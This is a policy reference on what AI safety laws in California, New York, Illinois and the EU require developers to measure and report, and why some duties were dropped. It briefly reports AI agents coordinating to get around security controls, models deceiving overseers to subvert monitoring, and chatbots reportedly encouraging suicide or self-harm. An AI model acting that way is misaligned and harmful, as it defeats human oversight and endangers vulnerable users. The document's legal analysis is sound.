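# The Feasibility of Measurement and Reporting Duties in AI Safety Legislation

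## What must AI developers measure and report, and what makes a duty feasible?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety laws increasingly require developers to measure certain things about their most powerful models and report the results. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a law since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act contains similar rules. Most of these duties concern frontier models, the general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train with very large amounts of computing power. Legislators fear that a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks on its own or escape its developer's control. Legislators also know much less about the models than the developers do.

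A measurement duty is a legal requirement to count, estimate or test something, whether or not anyone else sees the result. A reporting duty is a legal requirement to give information to a regulator or the public. The two usually occur together, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has examples of each without the other. The act, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer near that threshold has to count its operations, including those from later rounds of training, to know whether the act applies, but it doesn't have to publish the count. The act also requires the developer to publish the languages a model supports, which involves no measurement.

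The gap between the duty to measure and the duty to report matters more for risk. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer, meaning one whose annual revenue with affiliates exceeds $500 million, to publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. But the act does not say how to run an assessment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), observed that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Most of the duty to measure therefore comes from the developer's own framework. Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026) explains that a large developer that breaks its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer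 that promised only minimal measurements could comply by reporting them in full.

### Five kinds of duty

The duties now in law or before legislatures fall into five kinds, according to what the developer has to measure.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers use it mainly to set thresholds above which a legal duty applies. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. The EU's is a tenth of that, 10^25 FLOP, and a developer that crosses it must notify the European Commission within two weeks.

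Duties on capabilities and risk concern what a model could do if misused or acting on its own. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, also covers harmful manipulation. Some of this reporting covers developers' internal use of their models, including before any public release. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, through a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

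Incident reporting duties apply after something has gone wrong. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours. The EU Code's deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

User harms are a separate matter because they arise in ordinary chatbot conversations, with or without a frontier model. California's chatbot law, SB 243, deals with users who express suicidal thoughts.

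The newest kind of reporting duty concerns compute allocation, meaning how a developer divides its computing resources among research, safety work and serving customers. A California bill, SB 27, would require monthly reports on this split, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note in *Analyzing SB 27* that the reports would also include staff surveys on how much AI speeds up the company's own work.

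| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Kinds of duty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Capabilities and risk; incidents. Developers must count training compute but need not report it |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026, in effect from January 2027 | Much as SB 53, with a more detailed framework and faster incident reports |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 2026 | Capabilities and risk; incidents; a yearly third-party audit |
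| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Training compute; capabilities and risk; incidents |
| SB 243 (California) | In force since January 2026, annual reports from July 2027 | User harms |
| AB 1 (California) | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Capabilities and risk; incidents; embedded evaluators |
| SB 27 (California) | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Capabilities; compute allocation and AI's share of research |

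Illinois went further than the other two states in requiring checks on developers. Its law, signed on 6 July (WGLT, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*), makes developers pay for an outside review of their safety practices every year. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) treats this requirement as the law's main novelty. California's AB 1 would go further and place embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the company, at frontier developers. It would also lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 FLOP (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*).

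Congress could override much of this. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it by early December.

### The evidence dilemma

Reporting duties came before stricter regulation because lawmakers face what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a rule written today may lock in the wrong requirements, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having developers, who hold most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. The state then uses that evidence to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* shares some authors with the policy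 report behind SB 53, so it presents the approach as its designers see it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also supports this approach, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules.

The argument works only if a mistaken reporting duty does less damage than a mistaken limit. That seems right for most of the duties in the table, where a bad choice leads to wasted paperwork and perhaps false reassurance. The argument also assumes there is time to collect the evidence and act on it, and opinion has shifted on whether there is. Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of SB 27's sponsors, give median estimates that AI will match the best human AI researchers during 2027. They value the reports in SB 27 mostly as a way to verify its limits on research computing. Mowshowitz, a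 writer on AI policy, endorses SB 27 and accepts the risk of poor or overly aggressive implementation, though he says that risk would have kept him from endorsing a similar bill a year earlier.

Both camps need good measurements. Reporting numbers that nobody can compare or check does little to resolve the dilemma, and basing a limit on them is worse.

### Five criteria for a feasible duty

California's government has already produced part of a test for whether a duty is feasible. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, and asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on what the state should do instead. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) in June 2025, after a public draft drew more than 60 responses. The report endorses no particular bill. It considers whether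 a law should decide whom it covers by company size, training cost, a model's test results or its number of users, and compares such quantities on three points.

Determination time is how early a developer can know a value. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, since it has to budget for the computers. It can get test results only once there is a model to test, and can measure effects on society only once people are using the model. This timing limits what a law can require. A developer that learns only after release that it has crossed a threshold can hardly follow rules about how to collect training data, because it has already collected the data.

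Measurability covers both how hard a quantity is to measure and whether people agree on a method. Bommasani and colleagues warn that without such agreement, a law can stall while the parties argue over specifics.

A measurement is externally verifiable if someone other than the developer can make it too. An outside team can rerun a risk test if it has access to the model. Checking training compute may require information from inside the data centre, and the size of a training dataset may be impossible to observe from outside. The report cites an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, which led to widespread "null compliance". More recently, California's SB 813, which appears in the California Senate's *2026 Legislative and Budget Packages* (2026), sets up a framework for third-party assessments of AI risk.

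SB 53 includes all three points. The act directs California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions of who is covered. In doing so, the department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the act covers them, how complicated it is to determine coverage, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

Bommasani and colleagues devised these criteria for thresholds. This reference applies them to duties and adds two more, cost and usefulness, though the California Report discusses both in other chapters.

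The cost of a reporting duty depends heavily on whether the company already has the information. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies already have much of what a transparency law asks for, so publishing it costs little. Consistent with this, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the modest bills, which mirror industry practice, became law and the most demanding ones failed. The government that receives the reports also bears costs. The California Report puts the cost of running the US government's mandatory system for reporting cyber incidents in the billions of dollars over ten years, but judges that the benefits are probably far larger.

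A report is useful if it would change somebody's decision. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts information by who could act on it. Governments would receive the details of training runs. Safety test results and accounts of accidents and near misses would go to governments, independent experts, and other developers that share their own. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow definition of a reportable event, because broad definitions in other industries have buried important reports among trivial ones.

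### Two duties compared

SB 53 requires every transparency report to state the model's release date. The developer picks the date, so it knows the date in time to report it. The date is usually easy to establish, but staged releases can make it ambiguous. The act counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation, so a company that serves a few business customers in March and the public in May has two candidate dates. Outsiders can check a public launch, and reporting the date adds only a line to a document the company was going to publish anyway. The date has little value alone, but it lets anyone check whether the rest of the transparency report came out on time, since the act requires publication before or at release.

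The duty to report that a model has evaded its developer's control covers events that nobody can know in advance. SB 53 gives the developer 15 days from discovery to report, and a model that successfully deceives its overseers delays that discovery. The developer must also make several judgements to decide whether an incident is reportable. Loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. Without an injury, the developer must report if the model used deception to subvert its controls or monitoring, did so outside a test built to provoke such behaviour, and thereby showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, suggests how difficult these judgements can be. The lawyer Goli Mahdavi told Newsweek that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated, got around security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure.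 Her description mentions no injury, so on those facts alone the duty to report would depend on whether the agents had deceived their own developer and how much danger that revealed.

Incident reports are also hard to verify, because most of the evidence is in the developer's logs and outsiders may notice an incident only if the model damages something of theirs. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests, and from January 2027 the public will get an anonymized yearly summary. The California Report cites evidence that compliance is low even where reporting of adverse vaccine reactions is mandatory, so a legal duty may not ensure that developers report. The form is short, but the developer has to monitor its models continuously to fill it in, which is the main burden. A government would still plainly want this duty more than the other, because it concerns the danger the act exists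 to address and a single true report could justify emergency action.

So a duty's scores on four criteria don't determine how much it matters or whether it is worth keeping. The criteria help a drafter identify problems with the duty, which may be fixable by narrowing a definition or changing a deadline.

### How a state bill becomes law

Most of that fixing happens in the legislature, often late. A legislator introduces a state bill. In California, that legislator is called the bill's author, and the outside groups that promote it are called its sponsors. One or more policy committees then hold hearings, where supporters and opponents testify and members can demand amendments. Bills that would cost the state money also go through a fiscal committee. If the full chamber passes the bill, the other chamber repeats the process. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must vote again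 to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill.

SB 53 went from introduction to signature in under nine months. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, and the Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0, before it contained its main transparency duties. Wiener added those in July, after the California Report came out, and his office announced the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then added capability thresholds and a revenue threshold of $100 million. Amendments on 5 September raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and removed several duties. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate concurred on 13 September, by 29 votes to 8, and that the act entered the statute book on 29 September, the day Newsom signed it.

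New York's procedure allows another round of changes after the governor signs a bill. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, and lawmakers amended it the following March.

A bill's supporters may end up defending a text quite different from the one they first endorsed. When the Assembly committee last considered SB 53, on 11 September, its analysts cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had gone into print only late the week before.

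## Why did California drop a duty to count chatbots' conversations about suicide?

For most of 2025, SB 243, the bill that became California's chatbot law, would have required companies to report how often their chatbots brought up suicide with users. Amendments on 4 September removed that duty, six days before the Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1. According to The Decoder's *California set to pass first US law on AI companion chatbots*, supporters described the new text as a compromise between technical feasibility and meaningful protection. Infeasibility was a fair objection to how the duty was worded, but a weak reason to drop the duty.

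The act covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known products sold for this purpose, but general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT can also fall under the definition. Senator Steve Padilla wrote the bill after a 14-year-old in Florida, who had grown attached to a chatbot, died by suicide. Senator Josh Becker, who later introduced SB 27, was joint author of Padilla's bill.

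### From two counts to one

The bill would originally have required operators (the companies offering the chatbots) to report two numbers a year, according to *Companion chatbots* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text. These were how many times the operator had detected suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) in its users, and how many times a chatbot had brought up suicidal ideation or actions with a user. A third party would also have regularly audited operators' compliance.

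The committee's analysts found that the bill sent the reports to the Department of Health Care Services without telling the department what to do with them, and that it did not require the auditor to be independent. Padilla fixed both problems by July. Shortly before the September amendments, a California Legislature analysis described a version of the bill that still included both counts and the audits.

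| | March 2025 | July 2025 | Enacted October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly numbers | Suicidal ideation detected in users; times a chatbot brought up suicide | The same two | Crisis referrals issued |
| Other contents | None | None | Protocols for handling suicidal ideation |
| Recipient | Department of Health Care Services | Office of Suicide Prevention | Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 |
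| Audits | Regular, by a third party | Regular, by an independent third party, with a public summary | None |

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires each operator to report how many crisis referrals it issued in the preceding calendar year. A crisis referral is a notice pointing the user to a suicide hotline or similar service. The first reports are due from July 2027, so they should cover 2026. Operators must also describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The Office of Suicide Prevention will post data from the reports online.

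The number of referrals partly replaces the old count of how often operators detected suicidal thoughts. It roughly tracks that count because operators have to refer users who express such thoughts. Nothing replaces the old count of how often chatbots raised the subject. Operators must still have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing suicidal content, but they don't have to report how often it fails.

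The act also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it does not require them to report the results. It limits the reports to the listed items, and the results are not among them.

### Cost, free speech and feasibility

The Legislature's own accounts of the September amendments don't mention that the counts were dropped. The Assembly's floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), lists fewer notices to users, exemptions for video games and smart speakers, and self-reporting in place of audits. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) lists exemptions, the removal of audits and a later start. Documents from July suggest two motives, cost and free speech.

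A coalition of trade groups led by TechNet argued that the annual reports and audits would be expensive for general-purpose models and do little to reduce risk. In reply, *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already ran systems to detect suicidal ideation and direct users to help. It called it reasonable to assume that the companies also tracked how often those systems raised a flag. That answers the objection to counting users' messages, but not to counting the times chatbots themselves brought up suicide, which a company might have had no reason to track. The state's costs were small, since the health department expected its existing staff to handle the reports.

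The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2025), written a week later, raises the free-speech problem. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court had blocked key parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The court held that the law compelled speech about content, so it applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The committee's analysts warned that SB 243 might raise a similar question, because companies would have to identify and count particular things users said.

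They also saw reasons the bill might survive. It asked for less information than the social media law, did not concern political speech, and served suicide prevention, which they considered a clearly compelling interest. They noted Padilla's interest in narrowing the reporting section. The enacted version fits that aim well, since a company that counts its own referral notices is describing its own conduct. No opponent whose letter the committees quoted argued that companies would be unable to count these conversations. Concern about free speech is therefore at least as plausible an explanation for the change as concern about feasibility.

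Critics of the amended bill focused on losses other than the counts. Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support and warned that the bill would give parents "a false sense of protection". In its letter, the group named four faults, including the end of the audits and the wait until 2027 for any reports, but did not mention the missing counts. The legislative analyses listed eight supporters in mid-July and three on 10 September, with the same five opponents both times. One of the three remaining supporters, the California State Association of Psychiatrists, was still on record praising the bill for making companies track suicidal ideation among minors.

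After Newsom signed the bill in October, James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called it "basically a Nothing Burger" and blamed pressure from large technology companies. *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*, the Answer Detroit article that quotes him, also cites an estimate by Tech Oversight California that the industry spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against such measures. The spending is consistent with Steyer's explanation, but it doesn't show which objection persuaded the bill's authors.

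### How to count messages about suicide

A large chatbot service handles too many messages for people to read, so a company that wants to find the ones about suicide uses a classifier. This is a program that scores how likely each message is to concern a given subject and flags those above a chosen cut-off. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled. Two figures describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of relevant messages that it flags, and specificity is the share of irrelevant messages that it does not flag.

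Even a very accurate classifier gives a poor count of something rare. Suppose 500 out of 1,000,000 messages, or 0.05%, are about suicide. A classifier with 99% sensitivity flags 495 of them. If its specificity is 99.5%, it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 999,500 messages, or about 5,000. Only about 9% of its roughly 5,490 flags are therefore correct. A company that reported every flag as a message about suicide would report about 11 times the true number.

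The company could try to correct the total with arithmetic. If it knows both accuracy figures, it can estimate the true number of relevant messages, N, from the number of flags, F, and the total number of messages, T:

N = (F − (1 − specificity) × T) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, the formula gives (5,492.5 − 5,000) / 0.985 = 500, which is correct. But the result depends heavily on the company's estimate of the specificity. If the company believes the specificity is 99.5% when it is really 99.4%, the classifier will flag about 6,490 messages and the formula will give about 1,515, roughly three times the correct figure. If the specificity is really 99.6% and the company still assumes 99.5%, the formula gives a negative number.

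Human review works better. The company could pick 1,000 of the 5,490 flagged messages at random and have trained reviewers read them. They would find about 90 that really concern suicide, which implies about 495 among all the flagged messages, give or take about 90 at the usual 95% confidence level. The percentage margin of error depends mainly on how many messages the reviewers read, so a company with a thousand times as many flagged messages could also review 1,000 and get nearly the same percentage margin. At two minutes a message, the review would take about 33 hours.

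The number of missed messages is harder to estimate. In this example the classifier misses only five, among about 994,500 messages that it did not flag. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages would almost certainly contain none of the five, but reviewers might also find none if the classifier had missed nearly 3,000. They can get a better estimate by sampling heavily from messages that scored just below the cut-off, where most of the misses are likely to be. The company then weights each missed message they find by the number of messages it represents.

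A company could therefore publish a sound yearly estimate, with a margin of error, of how often users express suicidal thoughts. The original bill would have required an even easier figure, the number of times the operator "has detected" such thoughts, which a company could take straight from its logs. But a company with a poor classifier would detect fewer of them and report a lower number.

Reviewers also need a definition of what to count, which the act does not supply. They would have to decide whether to include a novelist drafting a scene about suicide, a student asking about suicide rates or someone worried about a friend. They would also need a unit of counting, since a user who writes 40 despairing messages in one night could count as 40 cases, one conversation or one person. These choices could change the total as much as the classifier does, but a regulator can settle them in a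 page of instructions.

### Who raised the subject?

The other requirement, to count how often a chatbot "brought up" suicide, was harder to meet because it did not include the word "detected". Read literally, it would have required companies to report the true total, which nobody could know exactly.

It was also unclear what to count. Analysts for the two Assembly committees read the same July text differently. The Privacy Committee's analysts took the duty to cover each time a chatbot "initiates or references suicide-related content", while the Judiciary Committee's analysts took it to cover only discussions that the chatbot started. If a user mentions suicide and the chatbot replies with a suicide hotline number, the reply counts only under the Privacy Committee's reading.

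On the narrower reading, a classifier can't rely on one message, because it has to find the first mention of suicide in the conversation and decide who made it. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, that mention may be weeks old. Users also hint at suicide without mentioning it. For example, someone might write that they can't see the point of anything any more, and the chatbot might ask whether they are thinking about suicide. The chatbot would then have raised the subject first, though a crisis counsellor might well have asked the same question. The count would mix careful replies with dangerous ones, and a company could lower it by making its chatbot avoid the question.

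Another problem is that a count of who raised suicide first would probably have missed the two most harmful conversations among the cases that led to the bill. In Belgium, a man told a chatbot that he would sacrifice himself to save the planet, and the chatbot reportedly encouraged him. The boy in Florida told a chatbot that he sometimes thought about killing himself, according to press reports of his family's lawsuit. Both died, and in the accounts the committees quoted, both had raised the subject themselves. The count might have included a third case, in Texas, where a chatbot reportedly suggested self-harm to a 17-year-old as a way of coping with sadness, although the bill's wording covered suicide and did not mention self-harm.

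It would be more useful to know how often a chatbot encouraged suicide or failed to offer help after the subject came up. Reviewers could judge this from the same sample of flagged conversations by reading the chatbot's reply and the messages just before it. Some cases would remain hard to judge. In the Florida boy's last exchange, the chatbot asked him to come home to it, which sounds harmless without the earlier conversations. Reviewers could mark such cases as uncertain, and the company could report how many there were.

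The feasibility objection was valid in that companies could not produce an exact count of conversations about suicide. The Legislature could have answered it by asking for an estimate from a reviewed sample, along with the method and the margin of error.

### Privacy and comparisons between companies

Human review requires employees or contractors to read conversations that the Assembly Committee on Judiciary described as "often deeply personal, emotionally charged, and in some cases therapeutic". SB 243, like its earlier versions, bars identifiers and personal information from the reports, but it doesn't limit who reads the conversations inside the company. Removing the account name may not hide a user's identity from reviewers, since people mention their schools, relatives and towns. Reviewing only a sample keeps the number of exposed messages small. Reviewers must read more of each conversation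 to work out who raised a subject, which is another reason to prefer judging the chatbot's reply.

The automated scanning is less of a new concern because the enacted law already depends on software that examines users' messages. An operator can hardly refer suicidal users to a hotline without first detecting them.

Comparing companies is a bigger difficulty, and it affects the number that California kept. Suppose two companies each handle the million messages in the earlier example and issue a referral for every flag. The first uses the classifier described there and makes about 5,490 referrals. The second sets a stricter cut-off, which lowers sensitivity to 90% and raises specificity to 99.9%, and makes about 1,450. The two companies' users are identical, and the second company misses 50 messages about suicide while the first misses five. But a reader of the Office's website might conclude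 from the referral counts that the second company's users were in less distress.

The act also restricts the reports to the listed items, so the Office won't learn from them how many users or messages a company's total comes from. Ten thousand referrals would be a far higher rate at an app with 50,000 users than at Character.AI, which the Privacy Committee's analysts said had more than 20 million. The chapter doesn't direct the Office to set a common definition or method either.

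The numbers would be more useful if the state gave all operators the same set of labelled test conversations and had each one report its classifier's sensitivity and specificity on them. Reporting referrals per million messages would also help.

Outsiders would still need a way to check the results, since the conversations are on the company's servers, and the audits would have provided one. Losing the audits probably did more damage than losing the counts, because without an independent check outsiders have to trust the company even when a number is well defined.

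### Audits return in 2026, but the counts do not

Several proposals to revise SB 243 followed within a year. A ballot measure proposed in January 2026, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), would have rewritten the law's chapter of the state code. It would have required independent child safety audits, with reports sent to the state, and required companies to give parents a way to be notified if a child expressed an intent to harm themselves.

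Padilla's SB 300 focused on sexually explicit material and did not change the reporting duty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) quotes trade groups' complaint that legislators were expanding SB 243 before anyone had seen it work. Their complaint about the lack of evidence was reasonable, since the first reports were still a year away, but the Legislature had itself chosen that delay.

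The main successor is SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, reports that the Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly passed it 64 to 4.

Adam's Law restores independent audits, though only for child safety. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. Operators that admit children must be audited by January 2029, or before they first release a chatbot if that is later, and every two years after that. Those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which may leave out many of the smaller companies that specialise in companion chatbots. The operator sends a summary of the audit to the Attorney General and posts a shorter one online. The Attorney General can obtain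 the full report for cause but must keep it confidential.

Earlier drafts would have made more information available. They required the Attorney General to publish a yearly report on the audits from 2028, but legislators removed that requirement, as the successive versions collected by CalMatters (2026) show. One draft would also have given researchers access to anonymised audit data, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the enacted law does not.

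From July 2027, the law requires an operator to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, and to summarise the results of any tests for each kind of harm. It doesn't bring back a count of conversations about suicide. Tests avoid much of the difficulty with the old count. If a tester writes a user's side of a conversation without mentioning suicide, any mention must come from the chatbot, and nobody has to read a real child's messages. But a company's test conversations may not resemble the months-long relationships with chatbots that worried the legislators who wrote SB 243. The law doesn't require operators to publish the assessments.

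In one respect, Adam's Law requires more accurate detection than the counts did. If an operator determines that a child is at credible and imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or give the child direct access to a crisis line. A company estimating a yearly total can tolerate many wrong flags because it can review a sample and correct the total, but that correction doesn't help it decide whether to contact a particular child's parents. If it acted on the flags in the earlier example without further checks, about ten out of every eleven alerts would be false.

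## How did frontier AI bills lose reporting duties, and which came back?

Frontier AI bills lost reporting duties much as SB 243 did, late in the process and with little public explanation. Between August 2024 and March 2026, amendments in California and New York removed independent audits, narrowed the range of incidents that developers must report, and made some reports confidential that developers would otherwise have published. Confidentiality explains some of these changes, and bargaining over what companies and governors would accept probably explains most of the rest. Technical infeasibility explains very little. In 2026, audits came back in Illinois's law and in proposals to Congress.

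### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set up a state office called the Frontier Model Division to receive developers' reports. According to a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), developers would have sent the Division their safety protocols, certified every year that they were complying with the law, and reported safety incidents within 72 hours. An incident counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers would therefore have had to report a theft of model weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves) even if no one had been hurt yet. From 2028, they would also have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model.

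Companies that run large computing clusters would also have had to identify any customer that bought enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer planned to train one, and keep the records for seven years. The committee's analysts called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments.

Senator Wiener amended SB 1047 in August 2024, and one of its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, published reasons for most of the changes. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives one reason that concerns technical feasibility. Under the earlier version, developers had to specify, before training a model, which tests they would run on it. Developers often design tests as they learn what a model can do, so they might not have been able to list them that early. The amended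 bill kept the duty but required developers to record the tests before deployment instead.

The other reasons were cost and enforcement. Stakeholders worried that the Frontier Model Division would add too much bureaucracy, so Wiener removed it and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. With no Division to receive their safety protocols and audit reports, developers would have had to publish redacted versions and give the Attorney General the full text on request, which would have made more information public.

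Another amendment weakened all the duties by limiting civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Calvin presents it as a response to fears of premature enforcement. A late or missing report rarely causes harm by itself, so a developer that ignored the reporting duties would have faced little risk of a fine.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. In his veto message, which the Assembly committee quoted at length a year later, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", and that it didn't account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face "severe consequences". In the quoted passages, he didn't object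 to the audits, the incident reports or the 72-hour deadline.

His main objection also fits poorly with his signing of SB 53 a year later, since that law too concentrates on the largest models and developers. Trade groups had already quoted the veto message against SB 53 in July 2025.

SB 1047's reporting duties seem to have failed mainly because they were in the same bill as liability and a ban on dangerous releases, neither of which was in the later bill. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have exposed developers to penalties if their models caused harm. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, opponents such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz focused on liability. The San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition.

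### SB 53 expands, then shrinks

When Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, he presented its duties as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law. He left out SB 1047's checks on computing customers and its yearly compliance certificates. A week later, he agreed to further amendments proposed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), and the bill was then at its broadest.

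One of these amendments would have required yearly audits from 2030. An independent auditor would have checked whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol, and would have listed any passages in the protocol that were too unclear to check. The committee's analysts accepted that there were too few qualified auditors in 2025 and set the date to give the market four years to grow.

Another would have required developers to tell the Attorney General the first time a model crossed one of their own danger thresholds. The analysts had evidence that companies already tracked such thresholds. Google had disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for cyberattack capabilities, and OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

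The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills go forward. The committee released it on 29 August with an amendment that weakened it, and dozens more changes followed on 5 September. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. He also said that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet. When the newspaper asked who had changed particular lines and why, a spokesperson replied that the office was "unable to answer these questions". In November, Wiener could not recall key details of the changes, according to the newspaper's article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

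The fullest official account of the changes is a list in the 11 September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The committee says all the listed changes were made "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the main changes with the objections in the letters that the committee quoted in July and September. The last column is a judgement based on those letters and the press reports.

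| Duty | July 2025 text | Text of 5 September 2025 | Opponents' objection | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | None quoted | Bargaining |
| Reporting theft of model weights | Any theft | Only if it results in death or injury | Incident reports had "vague triggers" | Bargaining |
| Reporting when a model first crosses a danger threshold | To the Attorney General within 15 days | None | Definitions of dangerous capabilities were vague | Bargaining |
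| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published on the developer's own schedule | Confidential summaries to Cal OES, normally every three months | Security and trade secrets | Confidentiality |
| Published account of tests and safeguards | "In specific detail" | The developer's general approach, with summaries of results | Detail would help attackers | Confidentiality |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million | Burden on smaller companies | Cost |
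| Maximum penalty | $10 million, for repeating the most serious violations | $1 million for any violation | Too high for paperwork errors | Bargaining |

The main reason to think the audits were bargained away is timing. People who commented on the draft of the California Report had warned that AI auditing was immature and lacked agreed standards. That was a real feasibility problem, but the bill already allowed more than four years to solve it, and legislators could have postponed the start again if auditors were still scarce in 2029. Removing the duty in 2025 did nothing more to help. The opponents' July letters don't mention audits because the committee had only just proposed them, and the audit requirement was gone by the next hearing, so nobody had to defend the deletion in public.

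Narrowing the duty to report stolen weights made it harder to carry out. Under the July text, a developer that detects a theft knows at once that it must report it. Under the final text, the developer must also find out whether the theft led to death or injury, which might happen months later and in another country. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards. A report made after the first injury comes too late to help the authorities prevent that injury. Developers have an obvious interest in keeping thefts quiet, but narrowing the duty doesn't resolve any technical objection to reporting them.

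The amendments narrowed other reportable incidents in the same way. Developers no longer had to report loss of control that damaged only property, or deception by a model unless it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The change on deception is better justified, because the July text, read literally, covered trivial deceptions and might have flooded the state with reports.

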